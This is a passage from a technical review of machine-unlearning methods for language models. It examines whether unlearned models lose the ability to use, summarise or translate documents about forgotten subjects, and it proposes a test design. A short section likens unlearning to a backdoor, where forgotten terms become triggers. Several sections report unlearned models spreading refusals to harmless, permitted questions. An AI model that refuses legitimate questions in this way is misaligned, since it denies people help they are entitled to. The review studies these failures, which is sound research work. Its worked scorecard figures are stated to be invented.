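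Shkabrii and colleagues found a related failure with names. They trained a small Llama model on 1,024 invented people, each with one of eight occupations and one of eight university majors. They then used RMU to make it forget the occupations of 256 of them but keep their majors. Accuracy on those occupations fell to about the level of guessing, but accuracy on the same people's majors also fell, from 99% to 19%, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing. Trying other layers and settings did not solve the problem. The questions about occupations and majors contained the same names, and RMU mostly failed to remove one fact about a person while keeping the other. Reading about a forgotten person requires a similar separation, because the model has to process the name normally without recalling the forgotten fact.

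Other methods gave different results on the ten Challenger questions. After gradient difference, the model's replies were poor or incoherent whichever way the word was written, which suggests broader damage. After NPO, the model was usually fluent but twice brought up the disaster in response to unrelated questions. After PDU, it was fluent on all ten, even though PDU had reduced Gemma's contextual score on TOFU to zero. A method can therefore pass a test for word-level filters in one setting and still destroy a model's ability to use documents in another.

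### When refusals spread

Some methods train the model to refuse questions about the forgotten subject. After DPO, Gemma said it couldn't answer when asked directly about Al-Kuwaiti's name. The model has learned to refuse that question, and no training example shows that it should respond differently when the prompt includes a relevant passage.

Refusal is a plausible reason for DPO's low contextual score, but there is little evidence for it. The one failure that Peng and colleagues print, the word "patrie", isn't a refusal. Counting the refusals among the other failures would show how much of the loss they explain. Model utility was also low after DPO, so some of the damage was probably more general.

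There is better evidence that refusals can spread to harmless questions. Peleg and colleagues tested JensUn, a method that trains the model to reply "No idea" to questions about what it is meant to forget. On the ten questions about other uses of "Challenger", the model inserted "No" into six of its replies. When the word was written with a lowercase c, it did so in two.

JensUn++ trains the model to reply with a complete sentence saying that it can't verify the information. The model answered all ten of those questions fluently. But it refused to say what year the shuttle Challenger first flew, which is not part of the disaster it was trained to forget. Its accuracy on questions this close to the forgotten topic fell from 44% to zero. With the full SUITE training set, whose retain examples include questions of this kind, accuracy was 36%. The retain examples seem to determine how far refusals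 extend beyond the forgotten topic, and neither training set contains examples in which the model should answer from a passage.

JensUn++ might make reading harder still, because some of its training examples show the model the first few words of a forgotten answer and teach it to break off and refuse. Peleg and colleagues found that these examples cut the share of facts about the disaster that the model revealed under at least one way of asking from 48% to zero. But a user who pastes in a document wants the model to continue after those first few words, and it is an open question whether the model will still break off when a passage supplies the answer.

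### Removing only the link to the next word

Shkabrii and colleagues propose PINT, which constrains a model's activations less than RMU does. A model can reproduce a memorised sentence only if its activations carry information about the next word. PINT tries to remove that information from the activations for forgotten text without forcing them all to one point.

It uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of how strongly two quantities depend on each other. Suppose a batch of forgotten text contains m positions at which the model predicts a word. The measure is

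HSIC = (1/m²) · tr(K H L H)

K is an m-by-m table of how similar the final-layer activations are at each pair of positions. L is a table of the same size, with a 1 wherever two positions have the same next word and a 0 elsewhere. H subtracts the averages, and tr sums the diagonal of the result. The value is high when similar activations tend to come before the same word, and across the whole distribution it is zero only if the activations carry no information about the next word. PINT minimises λ times this value plus a penalty for changing the final-layer activations of retained text, where λ sets the strength of forgetting.

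Shkabrii and colleagues also prove that the share of forgotten words the model predicts correctly can exceed a guessing baseline by at most C · √HSIC, where C measures how complicated the model's predictions are as a function of its activations. In their experiments, C never grew enough to cancel the fall in HSIC.

HSIC must be small whenever RMU's forget loss is small, but the reverse does not hold. Activations can therefore differ in useful ways without revealing the next forgotten word. On the test with occupations and majors, PINT reduced accuracy on occupations to about the level of guessing and kept 97% accuracy on majors. After PINT was applied to TOFU at moderate strength, the model was asked about Al-Kuwaiti's parents and replaced the florist and the game developer with an actor and a professor of literature. A retrained model also gave a fluent wrong answer.

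This looks promising for reading, since the names of forgotten people no longer seem to disable the model. But in their benchmark comparisons, Shkabrii and colleagues never give the model a passage that contains the answer. Their forget loss, like the others, contains no such passages, so it doesn't protect reading. It also penalises any link between "Basil Mahfouz" and the "Al-Kuwaiti" that follows, a link the model needs to copy the name from a document. At high strength, the model's answers about forgotten people also became less fluent. PINT's code is public, so other researchers could test a model unlearned with it on Peng and colleagues' contextual questions.

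## Does text on the forgotten subject disrupt harmless questions in the same prompt?

Text on the forgotten subject can disrupt answers to harmless questions in the same prompt, and with some methods the disruption is severe. In one test, a model unlearned with RMU answered 56% of general-knowledge questions correctly, but only 29% when each came after a question on a hazardous subject the model had been made to forget.

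Suppose the bank's assistant has already put the woman's forgotten income record in the prompt, and she asks whether a fixed-rate mortgage can be repaid early. The answer doesn't depend on her income, so the model could ignore the record and still answer correctly. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the model can use the forgotten text, which a contextual question would require. Failure is more informative, because a model that produces gibberish whenever the record is present won't be able to summarise it either.

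### Three tests

Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, call this ability forget-adjacent utility. Take a harmless question x with the correct answer y, and let T(x; c) be the same question with some text c from the forgotten subject added to the prompt. If s is the model's score on a question, then

U_ret = E[s(x, y)]

U_adj = E[s(T(x; c), y)]

Gap = U_ret − U_adj

U_ret is ordinary utility, U_adj is forget-adjacent utility, and E is an average over questions and added texts. The added text must leave the question and its answer unchanged, and the answer must not reveal the removed knowledge or help anyone work it out.

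Ling and colleagues took their harmless questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam with four options per question. The forgotten subjects were the hazardous biology and computer security covered by another set of multiple-choice questions, WMDP. They added forgotten material in three ways:

- They replaced a wrong option with a term from the forgotten subject. In a question about what a keloid is, one option became "SARS-CoV-2".
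- They put a WMDP question and its answer before the MMLU question.
- They put a short label, "biosecurity risk", before a question on something like accounting. For comparison, they also asked it with the label "general biology".

The table shows the percentage of questions that Zephyr-7B-β, an open model with about 7 billion weights, answered correctly. RMU-LAT combines RMU with adversarial training, which is meant to make the forgetting harder to undo. RA² is Ling and colleagues' own method.

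| Version of Zephyr | Plain MMLU | Term inserted | After a WMDP question | "Biosecurity risk" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 | 53.1 |
| RMU | 56.4 | 51.5 | 29.4 | 50.0 |
| RMU-LAT | 57.5 | 46.5 | 24.6 | 42.2 |
| RA² | 56.6 | 55.7 | 43.0 | 56.2 |

For the three unlearned models, these scores are within 1.2 points of the averages over ten training runs. All three methods cut accuracy on the hazardous biology questions from 64% to about 30%, so the models forgot to a similar degree.

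Unrelated text could distract any model, so the original model's scores serve as a baseline. Adding the WMDP question lowered the original's score by only 2.2 points, but it lowered RMU's by 27 points and RMU-LAT's to the level of guessing, so ordinary distraction explains very little of their loss. RA² lost 13.6 points, about half as much as RMU but still far more than the original.

Inserting a term helped the original model, presumably because a virus is easy to rule out as the definition of a keloid. The unlearned models' losses are therefore larger when measured against the original model on the same prompts than against their own plain scores. RA² scored 55.7, which is only 0.9 points below its plain score of 56.6 but 5.4 points below the original model.

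The label test is much weaker evidence. Every score in that column is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests that the test has only 64 questions. If so, the original model got 34 right, RMU 32 and RA² 36, and differences of two questions could easily be chance. Ling and colleagues also measured how far each model's scores for the four answer letters moved from the original's, and subtracted the movement under the "general biology" label from the movement under the "biosecurity risk" label. The difference was 0.60 for RA², 1.44 for RMU and 2.54 for RMU-LAT, so the "biosecurity risk" label disturbed RMU's scores more than RA²'s, even though it rarely changed the answer.

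The drop in score when a WMDP question is added to the prompt can mislead if it is reported alone. After JensUn, Zephyr showed no drop because it was guessing throughout, scoring about 24% with or without the question. On a second model, Qwen3-8B, adding the question lowered the score from 57.3% to 44.5% after RMU and from 66.6% to 50.6% after RA². The drop was larger after RA², but the scores were higher on both kinds of prompt.

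### What the replies look like

When Ling and colleagues asked which pigment gives plants their green colour, the RMU model named chlorophyll. When they added a note saying that the prompt came from a biosecurity risk review and that no operational instructions were needed, RMU replied "This is a saaaa". RMU-LAT's reply to the same prompt broke down into fragments such as "In / In", while RA² still named chlorophyll.

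Such breakdowns may not be typical. In a separate test, the models wrote answers to 500 MMLU questions that each followed a WMDP question. None of RMU's replies counted as degenerate, meaning empty, extremely short or highly repetitive. But its average ROUGE-L score against the correct answers was 18.1, compared with 27.9 for the original model and 21.0 for RA². In this test RMU seems to have failed mostly by giving wrong answers in readable text.

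### Asking two questions at once

Two groups have tested prompts that combine a question on the forgotten subject with harmless questions. Both reported large drops in performance, but neither group's results measure only the disruption caused by text on the forgotten subject.

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built the BLUR benchmark, which joins a question about forgotten material to one about retained material. One example is a question about what Harry Potter sees in the Mirror of Erised, followed by one about the name of Iorek Byrnison's kingdom, which comes from a different series of novels. The researchers took the original model's answer to the retained question alone and measured how much of its wording reappeared, in the same order, in the unlearned model's reply. With WMDP as the forgotten material, the overlap for a model unlearned with gradient ascent fell from 0.234 for the retained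 question alone to 0.056 for the pair. For a model unlearned with NPO, it fell from 0.188 to 0.057.

Most of the fall in these scores may come from the way BLUR measures answers. Hu and colleagues didn't report the original model's score on the pairs, but Ling and colleagues later did, and it was only 0.238. When the original model had to answer both questions, its reply contained less than a quarter of the wording it had used for the retained question alone. Gradient ascent similarly kept 24% of its single-question score, RMU kept 23% and NPO kept 30%. The comparison is rough because the original's single-question score is 1 by definition. The unlearned models do score well below the original on the pairs, but they also do so on retained questions alone, so the damage may be general.

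Hu and colleagues also used 50 questions that can't be split into a forgotten half and a retained half, such as how the One Ring and the Elder Wand reflect the corrupting influence of power. They had made the models forget Harry Potter but not *The Lord of the Rings*. A grading model scored more than 80% of the answers below 3 out of 5 for correct information about *The Lord of the Rings*. They graded five unlearned models but not the original model, whose answer in the paper claims that the One Ring isn't a physical object. It's also unclear how a model that has no information about the Elder Wand should answer.

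Jeung, Yoon and No (2025), in *SEPS*, paired questions about forgotten and retained TOFU authors, in both orders. Their score is

SEPS = max(R − F, 0)

where R is the average quality of the answers to the retained questions and F is the same for the forgotten ones. A perfect model would score 1. When the models had forgotten 1% of the authors, methods that don't prescribe a particular reply, including gradient ascent and NPO, all scored below 0.04. Methods that train the model to refuse scored between 0.157 and 0.279.

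The two groups of methods failed differently. After gradient ascent or NPO, answers to the retained question became about as poor as answers to a forgotten question asked alone. Ling and colleagues found the same kind of disruption. Models trained to refuse tended to answer whichever question came first and refuse the second, even when both were about retained authors. In that case, the second answer scored worse than the answer to a forgotten question asked alone. The prompt contained no forgotten text, so such text can't have been the cause. A likelier explanation is that the models were trained only on single questions.

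Jeung and colleagues therefore trained models on prompts that paired a retained question with a forgotten one. A version that learned to answer the retained question and reply "I don't know" to the forgotten one raised the score to 0.550. A version with no set reply to the forgotten question reached only 0.176 and still did poorly when that question came first. Both versions scored slightly lower on ordinary utility and forgetting than some of the best existing methods.

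### How much harm can one term do?

Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) followed up their work on RMU with *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*. They replaced one wrong MMLU option with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the WMDP forget set. They also used Zephyr. The last column gives the results for RNA, their proposed remedy. KL and MSE are two ways of keeping the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original's.

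| Method | Plain MMLU | Term inserted | Term inserted, with RNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 59.8 | – |
| RMU | 56.8 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| NPO with MSE | 56.2 | 43.2 | 46.3 |
| NPO with KL | 55.8 | 29.4 | 48.0 |
| SimNPO with MSE | 55.9 | 31.2 | 52.5 |
| DPO with MSE | 53.5 | 24.9 | 56.0 |

One irrelevant term in a wrong option reduced the DPO model's accuracy to chance. NPO and related methods generally did worse than RMU.

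Hu and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They ran a similar test on the same model but drew the inserted term at random from a list of words common in the forget set. RMU fell from 61.0 to 49.7, while NPO fell from 57.5 to 56.8 and gradient ascent rose from 57.8 to 58.5. They suggest that NPO and gradient ascent make forgotten terms less probable, so the model is also less likely to choose a wrong option containing one. But this should also apply to Dang and colleagues' NPO models, which got much worse.

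Differences in training seem more likely than the choice of inserted term to explain the disagreement over NPO. In Dang and colleagues' results, changing only NPO's retain loss from MSE to KL lowered the score by almost 14 points. "SARS-CoV-2" may be an unusually strong trigger, but Ling and colleagues modelled their insertion test on Dang and colleagues' and give the same term as their example. Their NPO model scored 54.5 with the insertion and 54.2 without. The studies agree that inserted terms harm RMU, but NPO's vulnerability seems to depend on how a developer applies it.

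Dang and colleagues also offer a theory of which terms should do the most harm. They assume that a forgotten term shifts the question's activations by random noise with variance η. The resulting change in the model's output, Δ, then follows

Δ ~ N(0, η JᵀJ)

This is a normal distribution centred on zero, and J measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the activations. A term should be more disruptive if it disturbs the activations more (a larger η) or appears in a question where the output is more sensitive to them. The theory also predicts that RMU will be more fragile when the developer sets its target further out, with a larger c. Dang and colleagues confirmed this by trying different values of c. Their main experiments insert only "SARS-CoV-2", so they don't rank terms by how disruptive they are.

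### Adding noise to the retain set

Dang and colleagues compare unlearning to a backdoor attack, in which someone secretly trains a model to misbehave whenever a trigger word appears. On this view, unlearning accidentally turns words from the forget set into triggers, as it did with "Challenger" in Peleg and colleagues' test.

Their remedy, random noise augmentation (RNA), changes only the part of training that protects the retain set:

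1. Pass a retained text through the frozen original model.
2. At one chosen layer, add a small amount of random noise with variance ν to the activations.
3. Use the resulting activations or predictions as the target for the model being unlearned, in place of the exact originals.
4. Train on the forget set as before.

RNA is meant to make the model less sensitive to small disturbances, including those from a forgotten term. It raised every score in the table above, though the RMU model recovered only 5 of the 12.5 points that separated it from the original model. Ordinary accuracy on MMLU barely changed.

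The theoretical guarantee is modest. Dang and colleagues estimate the probability that RNA cancels the harm from a forgotten term as

P ≈ 1/2 − (1/π) · arctan(√(η/ν) / (1 + g′/g))

g and g′ measure how steeply the model's loss changes with its activations, without and with the forgotten term. More noise raises P, but never above one half. In practice, too much noise began to reduce accuracy.

It's also not obvious why the method works for RMU. RMU's retain term is a squared distance, so if the noise is added at the layer where that distance is measured, it cancels out of the average training step. Any benefit would then have to come from random variation between steps. Dang and colleagues' proof instead assumes that the finished model's activations are noisy.

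RNA has a drawback for developers who want to prevent harm. When Dang and colleagues trained the models on small numbers of examples from the forget set, those unlearned with RNA recovered the hazardous knowledge faster than the others.

### Moving forgotten text towards retained text

Ling and colleagues think the problem lies in where unlearning sends the activations. RMU pulls them towards a random point, and later layers may never have had to process anything like it. RA² (retain-anchored attraction) moves them towards activations that ordinary text produces:

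1. Pass retained text through the model and collect the activations at one layer. For Zephyr this was layer 7.
2. Choose 5,000 of these activations as anchors, spreading them out by repeatedly picking the one furthest from those already chosen.
3. For each token of forgotten text, find the nearest anchors (three for Zephyr) and give the closer ones more weight.
4. Train the model to turn the token's activation towards those anchors.
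5. At the next layer, keep the activations of retained text close to the original model's.

The anchors are also updated from retained text as training goes on. The forget loss is

L_attr = E_F[Σ α_j · (1 − cos(h, r_j))]

where h is the token's activation, r_j is one of its nearest anchors and α_j is that anchor's weight. The cosine is 1 when h and r_j point in the same direction, so minimising the loss lines them up.

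The best evidence for this explanation comes from a test in which Ling and colleagues pushed forgotten activations away from the anchors instead of toward them and left the rest of the method unchanged. The reversed version scored 57.1 on plain MMLU but only 24.0 after a WMDP question, compared with 43.0 for the normal version. Both versions forgot about the same amount, so the difference must come from where the activations ended up.

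The strength of forgetting still matters. In another set of runs, Ling and colleagues varied how hard RA² pulls:

| Strength | WMDP accuracy (lower is better) | MMLU after a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0067 | 49.7 | 53.9 |
| 0.0100 | 30.6 | 44.6 |
| 0.0133 | 28.1 | 32.6 |

Scores in the third row are only 2.5 points lower than in the second on hazardous knowledge, but 12 points lower on harmless questions. A developer who insists on the lowest possible WMDP score could lose most of the method's advantage.

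RA²'s lead over older methods is also less clear than it appears in the main comparison. In an appendix, plain NPO reduced WMDP accuracy to 29.9% and scored 45.3 after a WMDP question, slightly better than RA² alone, but it lost about two points on plain MMLU. Adding RA²'s anchors to NPO raised the score after a WMDP question to 49.1 and recovered most of the plain MMLU loss, so the two methods may work best together.

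These tests don't show whether a model can still read the forgotten text after RNA or RA², because the correct answers never depended on that text. RA² might help with harmless questions but make some documents harder to read. If the activations for "Al-Kuwaiti" move close to those of other surnames, the name may stop disrupting the prompt, but the model could also copy the wrong surname from a biography. RA² sends different words to different anchors, so it should preserve more distinctions than RMU does, but it is unknown whether it preserves enough for the model to copy a name or a salary correctly. Ling and colleagues also caution that prompts containing retrieved documents may give different results from the ones they tested.

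## Can unlearned models still summarise and translate, and how can one test it?

Unlearning can make a model worse at summarising and translating the texts it was made to forget. The direct evidence comes from two 2023 experiments on small models, each trained for a single task. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a test in which a chat model summarises or translates documents on a subject it has unlearned. The studies of chat models described so far tested them with question answering.

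### Forgotten conversations and sentences

In *Unlearn What You Want to Forget*, Chen and Yang (2023) trained two sizes of T5, an older Google language model, to summarise chat conversations, then made the models forget conversations involving certain speakers. To test the forgetting, they had the models summarise those conversations again and scored the results against reference summaries, counting a lower score as better forgetting. But the conversations were in the prompt, so a score well below that of a model retrained without them suggests that the unlearned model had become worse at reading them.

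The table shows ROUGE-1, which measures overlap in individual words.

| Model and share forgotten | Retrained, forgotten conversations | Unlearned, forgotten conversations | Retrained, new conversations | Unlearned, new conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base, 0.5% | 42.4 | 38.4 | 46.8 | 46.8 |
| T5-base, 10% | 41.4 | 33.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| T5-3b, 0.5% | 50.4 | 41.0 | 52.8 | 53.6 |
| T5-3b, 10% | 48.2 | 36.2 | 50.8 | 52.0 |

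The unlearned models summarised new conversations at least as well as the retrained models, but scored 4 to 12 points lower than them on the forgotten conversations.

Comparing the unlearned models with the originals would have greatly exaggerated the loss of reading ability. Before unlearning, T5-base scored 70.2 on the conversations in the first row because it had been trained on their reference summaries. Unlearning lowered its score by 31.8 points, but retraining lowered it by 27.8, so only the remaining 4 points suggest a loss of reading ability.

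The way Chen and Yang trained their models makes such a loss likely. Their forget term is

−Σ KL(p₀(· | d) ‖ p(· | d))

where d is a forgotten conversation, and p₀ and p are the probabilities that the original and current models give to possible summaries of it. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Minimising this term pushes the model's summary of d further and further from the original's. On TOFU, damage to reading is a side effect of unlearning, but here the training directly targets the model's response to the document.

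In *KGA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment on German-to-English translation, using a model with only 91 million weights. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation in sequences of up to four words.

| Model | Forgotten sentences | New sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.2 | 29.0 |
| Retrained | 31.5 | 28.6 |
| KGA | 29.4 | 28.4 |
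| Bad teacher | 0.0 | 28.1 |

The "bad teacher" method trains a model to treat forgotten sentences as a model with random weights would. The model could no longer translate those sentences, but it translated others almost as well as before. RMU had a similar effect on question answering on TOFU. KGA, Wang and colleagues' own method, aims to make the model treat forgotten sentences like any others it hasn't seen, and it came within about two points of the retrained model. Wang and colleagues argue that forgetting a sentence shouldn't leave a model unable to handle it, and Peng and colleagues later took the same position on chat models.

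They also found a case in which perfect unlearning makes translation worse. When they removed every training example with "sister" in the English text, the retrained model translated the German *Schwester* as "nurse", another meaning of the word. The KGA model gave "girl" for the word alone and "nurses" in a sentence. The prompt contained only the German word, so the English one had to come from the weights.

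### A copyright study that came close

In 2024, researchers tested summarising and unlearning on a modern chat model, but never together. In *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark, CoTaEval, from news articles and book chapters to test whether methods that stop a model from reproducing protected text also stop it from using its facts, which copyright doesn't protect. They tried eight methods: an instruction in the prompt, three ways of altering the model's word choices as it writes, and four kinds of unlearning. The unlearning methods were gradient ascent, two variants that also protect a retain set, and training the model to reply "I don't know".

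In one CoTaEval setting, Llama 2 models answered questions about articles and summarised book chapters with the protected text in the prompt, but Wei and colleagues didn't apply unlearning. In the other, they trained a Llama 2 model on the articles, made it unlearn some of them and asked questions it had to answer from memory. They left books out of this setting because a model can't summarise a chapter without seeing it, and if the chapter were in the prompt, they would have struggled to tell whether matching text came from the prompt or from the model's memory. CoTaEval has no translation task, and Wei and colleagues didn't test NPO or RMU.

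Their results do show why a test needs documents on other subjects. They scored answers by word overlap with the correct answer. After unlearning, scores fell from 40.5 to between 16.9 and 28.3 on the protected articles, depending on the method, and from 40.6 to between 15.9 and 25.8 on other articles from the same collection. The model had become worse at the whole task, but someone who looked only at the protected articles might have concluded that the methods had removed just those articles.

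### What each task demands

A model can often answer a question by finding one phrase in a passage and copying it. To summarise, it has to follow the whole passage, decide what matters and keep track of who did what, but it can leave out a difficult detail or write "the author" in place of a name. To translate, it has to render nearly every name and claim, and supply words that aren't in the prompt, such as *Schwester* for "sister".

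A small loss per fact can therefore become a large loss per document. Suppose an unlearned model handles each forgotten fact correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. It would correctly answer 95% of questions that need one such fact, but it would get every fact right in only 81% of summaries that need four and 36% of translations that contain twenty. In practice, errors probably cluster in particular documents, so the real decline may be less steep.

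The possible causes of reading loss lead to different predictions for the three tasks. Nobody appears to have tested these predictions on chat models.

| Cause of the loss | Answering | Summarising | Translating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training penalises the forgotten answers | Wrong if the answer needs a penalised word | Vague, missing or altered details | Wrong names and facts, mainly when translating into the language used for unlearning |
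| Training scrambles activations for forgotten text | Gibberish or wrong answers | Gibberish, or a summary unrelated to the document | Gibberish or wrong content, mainly when translating from the language used for unlearning |
| A forgotten name triggers the failure | Fails if the name appears | Fails, but recovers if a placeholder replaces the name | Fails, but recovers if a placeholder replaces the name |
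| Refusals spread | Frequent refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewest refusals |

The prediction about refusals assumes that they spread most easily to prompts that resemble the training examples, which are questions. A request to translate a page looks quite different. The same reasoning might apply to other kinds of unlearning based on questions and answers. If so, a model could translate a forgotten biography better than its contextual score suggests, even though translating is the harder task.

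The predictions about the direction of translation assume that forgetting is partly tied to a language, and some evidence supports this. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) describes unlearning TOFU authors in different languages with GradDiff. After unlearning in English, the probability score for the forgotten English answers fell from 0.98 to 0.00. After unlearning in Hindi, it fell only to 0.78. Script matters too. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), a model unlearned in English passed TOFU's forgetting test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Roman letters, but failed it in Hindi written in Devanagari.

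These experiments measured recall, so they don't show that reading loss is tied to language in the same way. Having unlearned models translate forgotten biographies between English and Hindi, in both directions, would help test this. Hindi would suit the test better than Spanish because a name like "Al-Kuwaiti" looks the same in Spanish as in English.

### Building the test

A researcher could build a test from TOFU's invented authors:

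1. Write new biographies of the forgotten authors, each a few paragraphs long. Keep them out of all training, including the unlearning, so that no model can have memorised a reference summary or translation.
2. Write matched biographies of other authors, with the same length, structure and number of facts.
3. Make a second copy of every biography with one fact changed.
4. Give all the documents to the original model, the unlearned model and, if possible, a retrained model. Ask each model to answer questions about every document, summarise it and translate it.

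The matched documents need to be about as hard as the forgotten ones. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) offers a precedent for matching real subjects. It pairs, for example, two storms from the same season, with comparable facts about casualties and damage but different correct answers.

The altered copies show whether the model is using the document or its memory. Suppose the woman's income record gives her salary as £38,000 and the altered copy gives £43,000. If the model's summary of the altered copy gives £43,000, the model read the document. If the summary gives £38,000, the model used its memory, so the unlearning has also failed. This avoids the problem that led Wei and colleagues to leave out books, because a fact that appears only in the altered copy can't have come from training.

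The altered fact must be consistent throughout the document. If the edit moves an author's childhood from Karachi to Lahore, a later sentence about Karachi's coast would give the model two possible answers. The fact should also be important enough that any reasonable summary would include it, since a summary could leave out a minor detail for other reasons. The old fact should be hard to guess. The retrained model can be used to check this, because it can produce the old fact only by guessing.

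In a related test, Peng and colleagues gave Gemma a prompt containing a true sentence and a conflicting false one. The judge score was 0.575 after NPO, 0.600 after UNDIAL and 0.005 after RMU. RMU clearly failed, but the other scores are hard to interpret. If nothing in the prompt indicates which sentence is true, a model that has forgotten the author can only guess, so a higher score could mean that some memory remained. An altered document avoids this problem because it contains only one version of the fact.

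### Choosing the measures

The test should use written answers, not multiple choice. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) reports that models unlearned with NPO scored about as high on general multiple-choice questions as models unlearned with methods like RMU, but substantially worse when they had to write their own answers.

The judge score already measures factual match for questions. For summaries, the researcher can list each document's main facts in advance and measure coverage, the share of these facts that the summary states correctly. Separately counting claims that the document doesn't support would catch inventions like the environmental scientist that UNDIAL added to Hina Ameen's biography.

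ROUGE-L measures word overlap, which is a poor substitute for checking how much of the source a summary covers. One of the methods in CoTaEval adds random noise to the model's choice of words. With the protected text in the prompt, it reduced the larger Llama 2 model's score on news questions from 59.5 to 12.0. The model's ROUGE-L score on book summaries fell only from 15.6 to 14.5, which is within the margin of error. It seems more likely that ROUGE-L barely detected the damage than that the noise barely affected summarising, since the same noise cut the model's MMLU score from 61.9 to 36.1.

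For translation, the main measure should be adequacy, the share of the document's claims that the translation conveys correctly. BLEU can't replace it because it measures overlap with a reference translation, so a translation with one wrong salary could still score well. Bilingual readers should grade a sample to check any automatic judge. Some reference translations already exist. *Multilingual Amnesia* used Google Translate on TOFU and had native speakers check 100 examples in each language. The speakers found the meaning accurate, but TOFU's sentences are short, so longer biographies would need new translations.

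The researcher should also record how often each model refuses, produces gibberish or writes in the wrong language. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) gives examples of an unlearned Llama 3.1 model replying in Spanish to questions in English and German. One reply correctly gave a person's birthplace as Russia. A judge that checked only the facts would pass it, but it would be useless to someone who had asked for a translation into German.

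### A worked scorecard

To find the loss that is specific to the forgotten subject, the researcher subtracts the change on matched documents from the change on forgotten ones:

Specific loss = (F₀ − F₁) − (M₀ − M₁)

F and M are the scores on forgotten and matched documents, with 0 for before unlearning and 1 for after. The numbers in this example are invented percentages, and the documents are unaltered.

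| Task and measure | F₀ | F₁ | M₀ | M₁ | Specific loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering, factual match | 96 | 84 | 95 | 93 | 10 |
| Summarising, coverage | 80 | 62 | 79 | 73 | 12 |
| Translating, adequacy | 90 | 58 | 91 | 81 | 22 |

Translation scores fell by 32 points on the forgotten documents and by 10 on the matched documents. The 10-point drop reflects general damage, so the loss specific to the forgotten subject is 22 points. This subtraction assumes that general damage lowers both groups' scores by the same number of points, which is more plausible if the scores were similar before unlearning.

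The test also needs enough documents. With one question per document and 100 documents in each group, chance could shift the specific loss for answering by about 10 points in either direction, which is as large as the loss itself. With 400 documents in each group, the margin would be about 5 points.

The scorecard can't show how much memory contributed to the answers. The altered documents can. Suppose the models gave these answers when asked about the changed facts in the forgotten authors' biographies:

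| Model | New fact | Old fact | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86 | 11 | 3 |
| Unlearned | 78 | 7 | 15 |
| Retrained | 95 | 1 | 4 |

The unlearned model gave the old fact 7% of the time, compared with 1% for the retrained model, so some memory probably survived. The original model gave it 11% of the time, even though the document contradicted it. Because its memory sometimes overrode the document, the original model isn't a reliable baseline for measuring how well a model uses what it reads.

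The unlearned model seems to have lost only 8 points of reading ability compared with the original, but it is 17 points behind the retrained model. If the retrained and unlearned models scored 95 and 93 on altered documents about the matched authors, 2 of those 17 points would be general damage and the other 15 would be the specific loss. The specific loss was only 10 points on the first scorecard, probably because leftover memory helped the unlearned model when the document agreed with that memory.

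## Can unlearning be done without losing the ability to read?

Peng and colleagues restored most of the lost reading ability by adding one term to the training objective. With this term, Gemma answered at least 85% of the contextual questions correctly after each of seven unlearning methods. The evidence that the term doesn't undo the unlearning is weaker, partly because the same 200 questions were used for both training and testing. Other researchers leave the weights unchanged. They either keep facts in a database, where a developer can delete them, or instruct the model not to discuss the forgotten subject. Neither approach guarantees that the system will use a pasted document.

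### The context term

Most unlearning objectives have a forget term and a retain term, and neither involves a passage. Peng and colleagues add a third term, so that training minimises

J(w) = −λ_f · L_f(F, w) + λ_r · L_r(R, w) + λ_c · C(F_ctx, w)

Here w is the model's weights, F is the forget set and R is the retain set. L_f and L_r are the losses on F and R, and the minus sign means that minimising J makes the model worse at the forgotten answers. F_ctx is the forget set with a supporting passage added to each question. The developer chooses the three λs, which set how much each term counts.

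C measures how far the model's replies to contextual questions have moved from the original model's:

1. Pair a forgotten question q with a passage c that contains the answer.
2. Give both to the frozen original model and record its output distribution, which is the probability it gives to every possible next word at each point in the reply.
3. Give the same prompt to the model being unlearned.
4. Calculate the KL divergence between the two distributions and average it over the forget set.

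For a single next word, the KL divergence is

KL(p ‖ p₀) = Σ p(y) · log(p(y) / p₀(y))

where p is the current model's distribution, p₀ is the original's, and the sum runs over every possible word y. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose a passage says that Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi. The original model gives "Karachi" a probability of 0.98, "Tokyo" 0.01 and all other words combined 0.01. The divergence is about 3.1 if unlearning changes these to 0.20, 0.79 and 0.01, but only about 0.03 if it changes them to 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. The penalty is largest when the current model gives a high probability to a word that the original considered very unlikely, such as an invented city or a meaningless syllable.

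The original model's weights and the contextual prompts don't change during unlearning, so the original model's outputs are the same in every epoch. A developer can therefore compute them once and store them for reuse. The model being unlearned still has to process the extra prompts in each epoch, so training will take somewhat longer.

The context term trains the model to match the original model's replies rather than a set of correct answers. Peng and colleagues want to preserve the model's existing reading ability, and they argue that developers don't usually have better replies to train on. But the original model still contains information about the forgotten authors, which can affect its replies. When asked how Al-Kuwaiti brings Kuwait into his writings, for example, it gave an answer that included "cultural references and personal anecdotes", which aren't in the passage. That phrase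 may be harmless padding or a trace of the training data, and the context term trains the new model to reproduce it either way. A model retrained without the forgotten data would give cleaner targets, but a developer who had one wouldn't need unlearning.

### Scores with the term added

The table shows judge scores and model utility on TOFU, before and after Peng and colleagues added the context term.

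| Model | Method | Contextual (higher is better) | Direct (lower is better) | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | NPO | 0.81 → 0.98 | 0.19 → 0.25 | 0.57 → 0.57 |
| Gemma-2B-IT | RMU | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.60 → 0.57 |
| Gemma-2B-IT | UNDIAL | 0.82 → 0.98 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.54 → 0.55 |
| Gemma-2B-IT | DPO | 0.555 → 0.855 | 0.135 → 0.19 | 0.475 → 0.48 |
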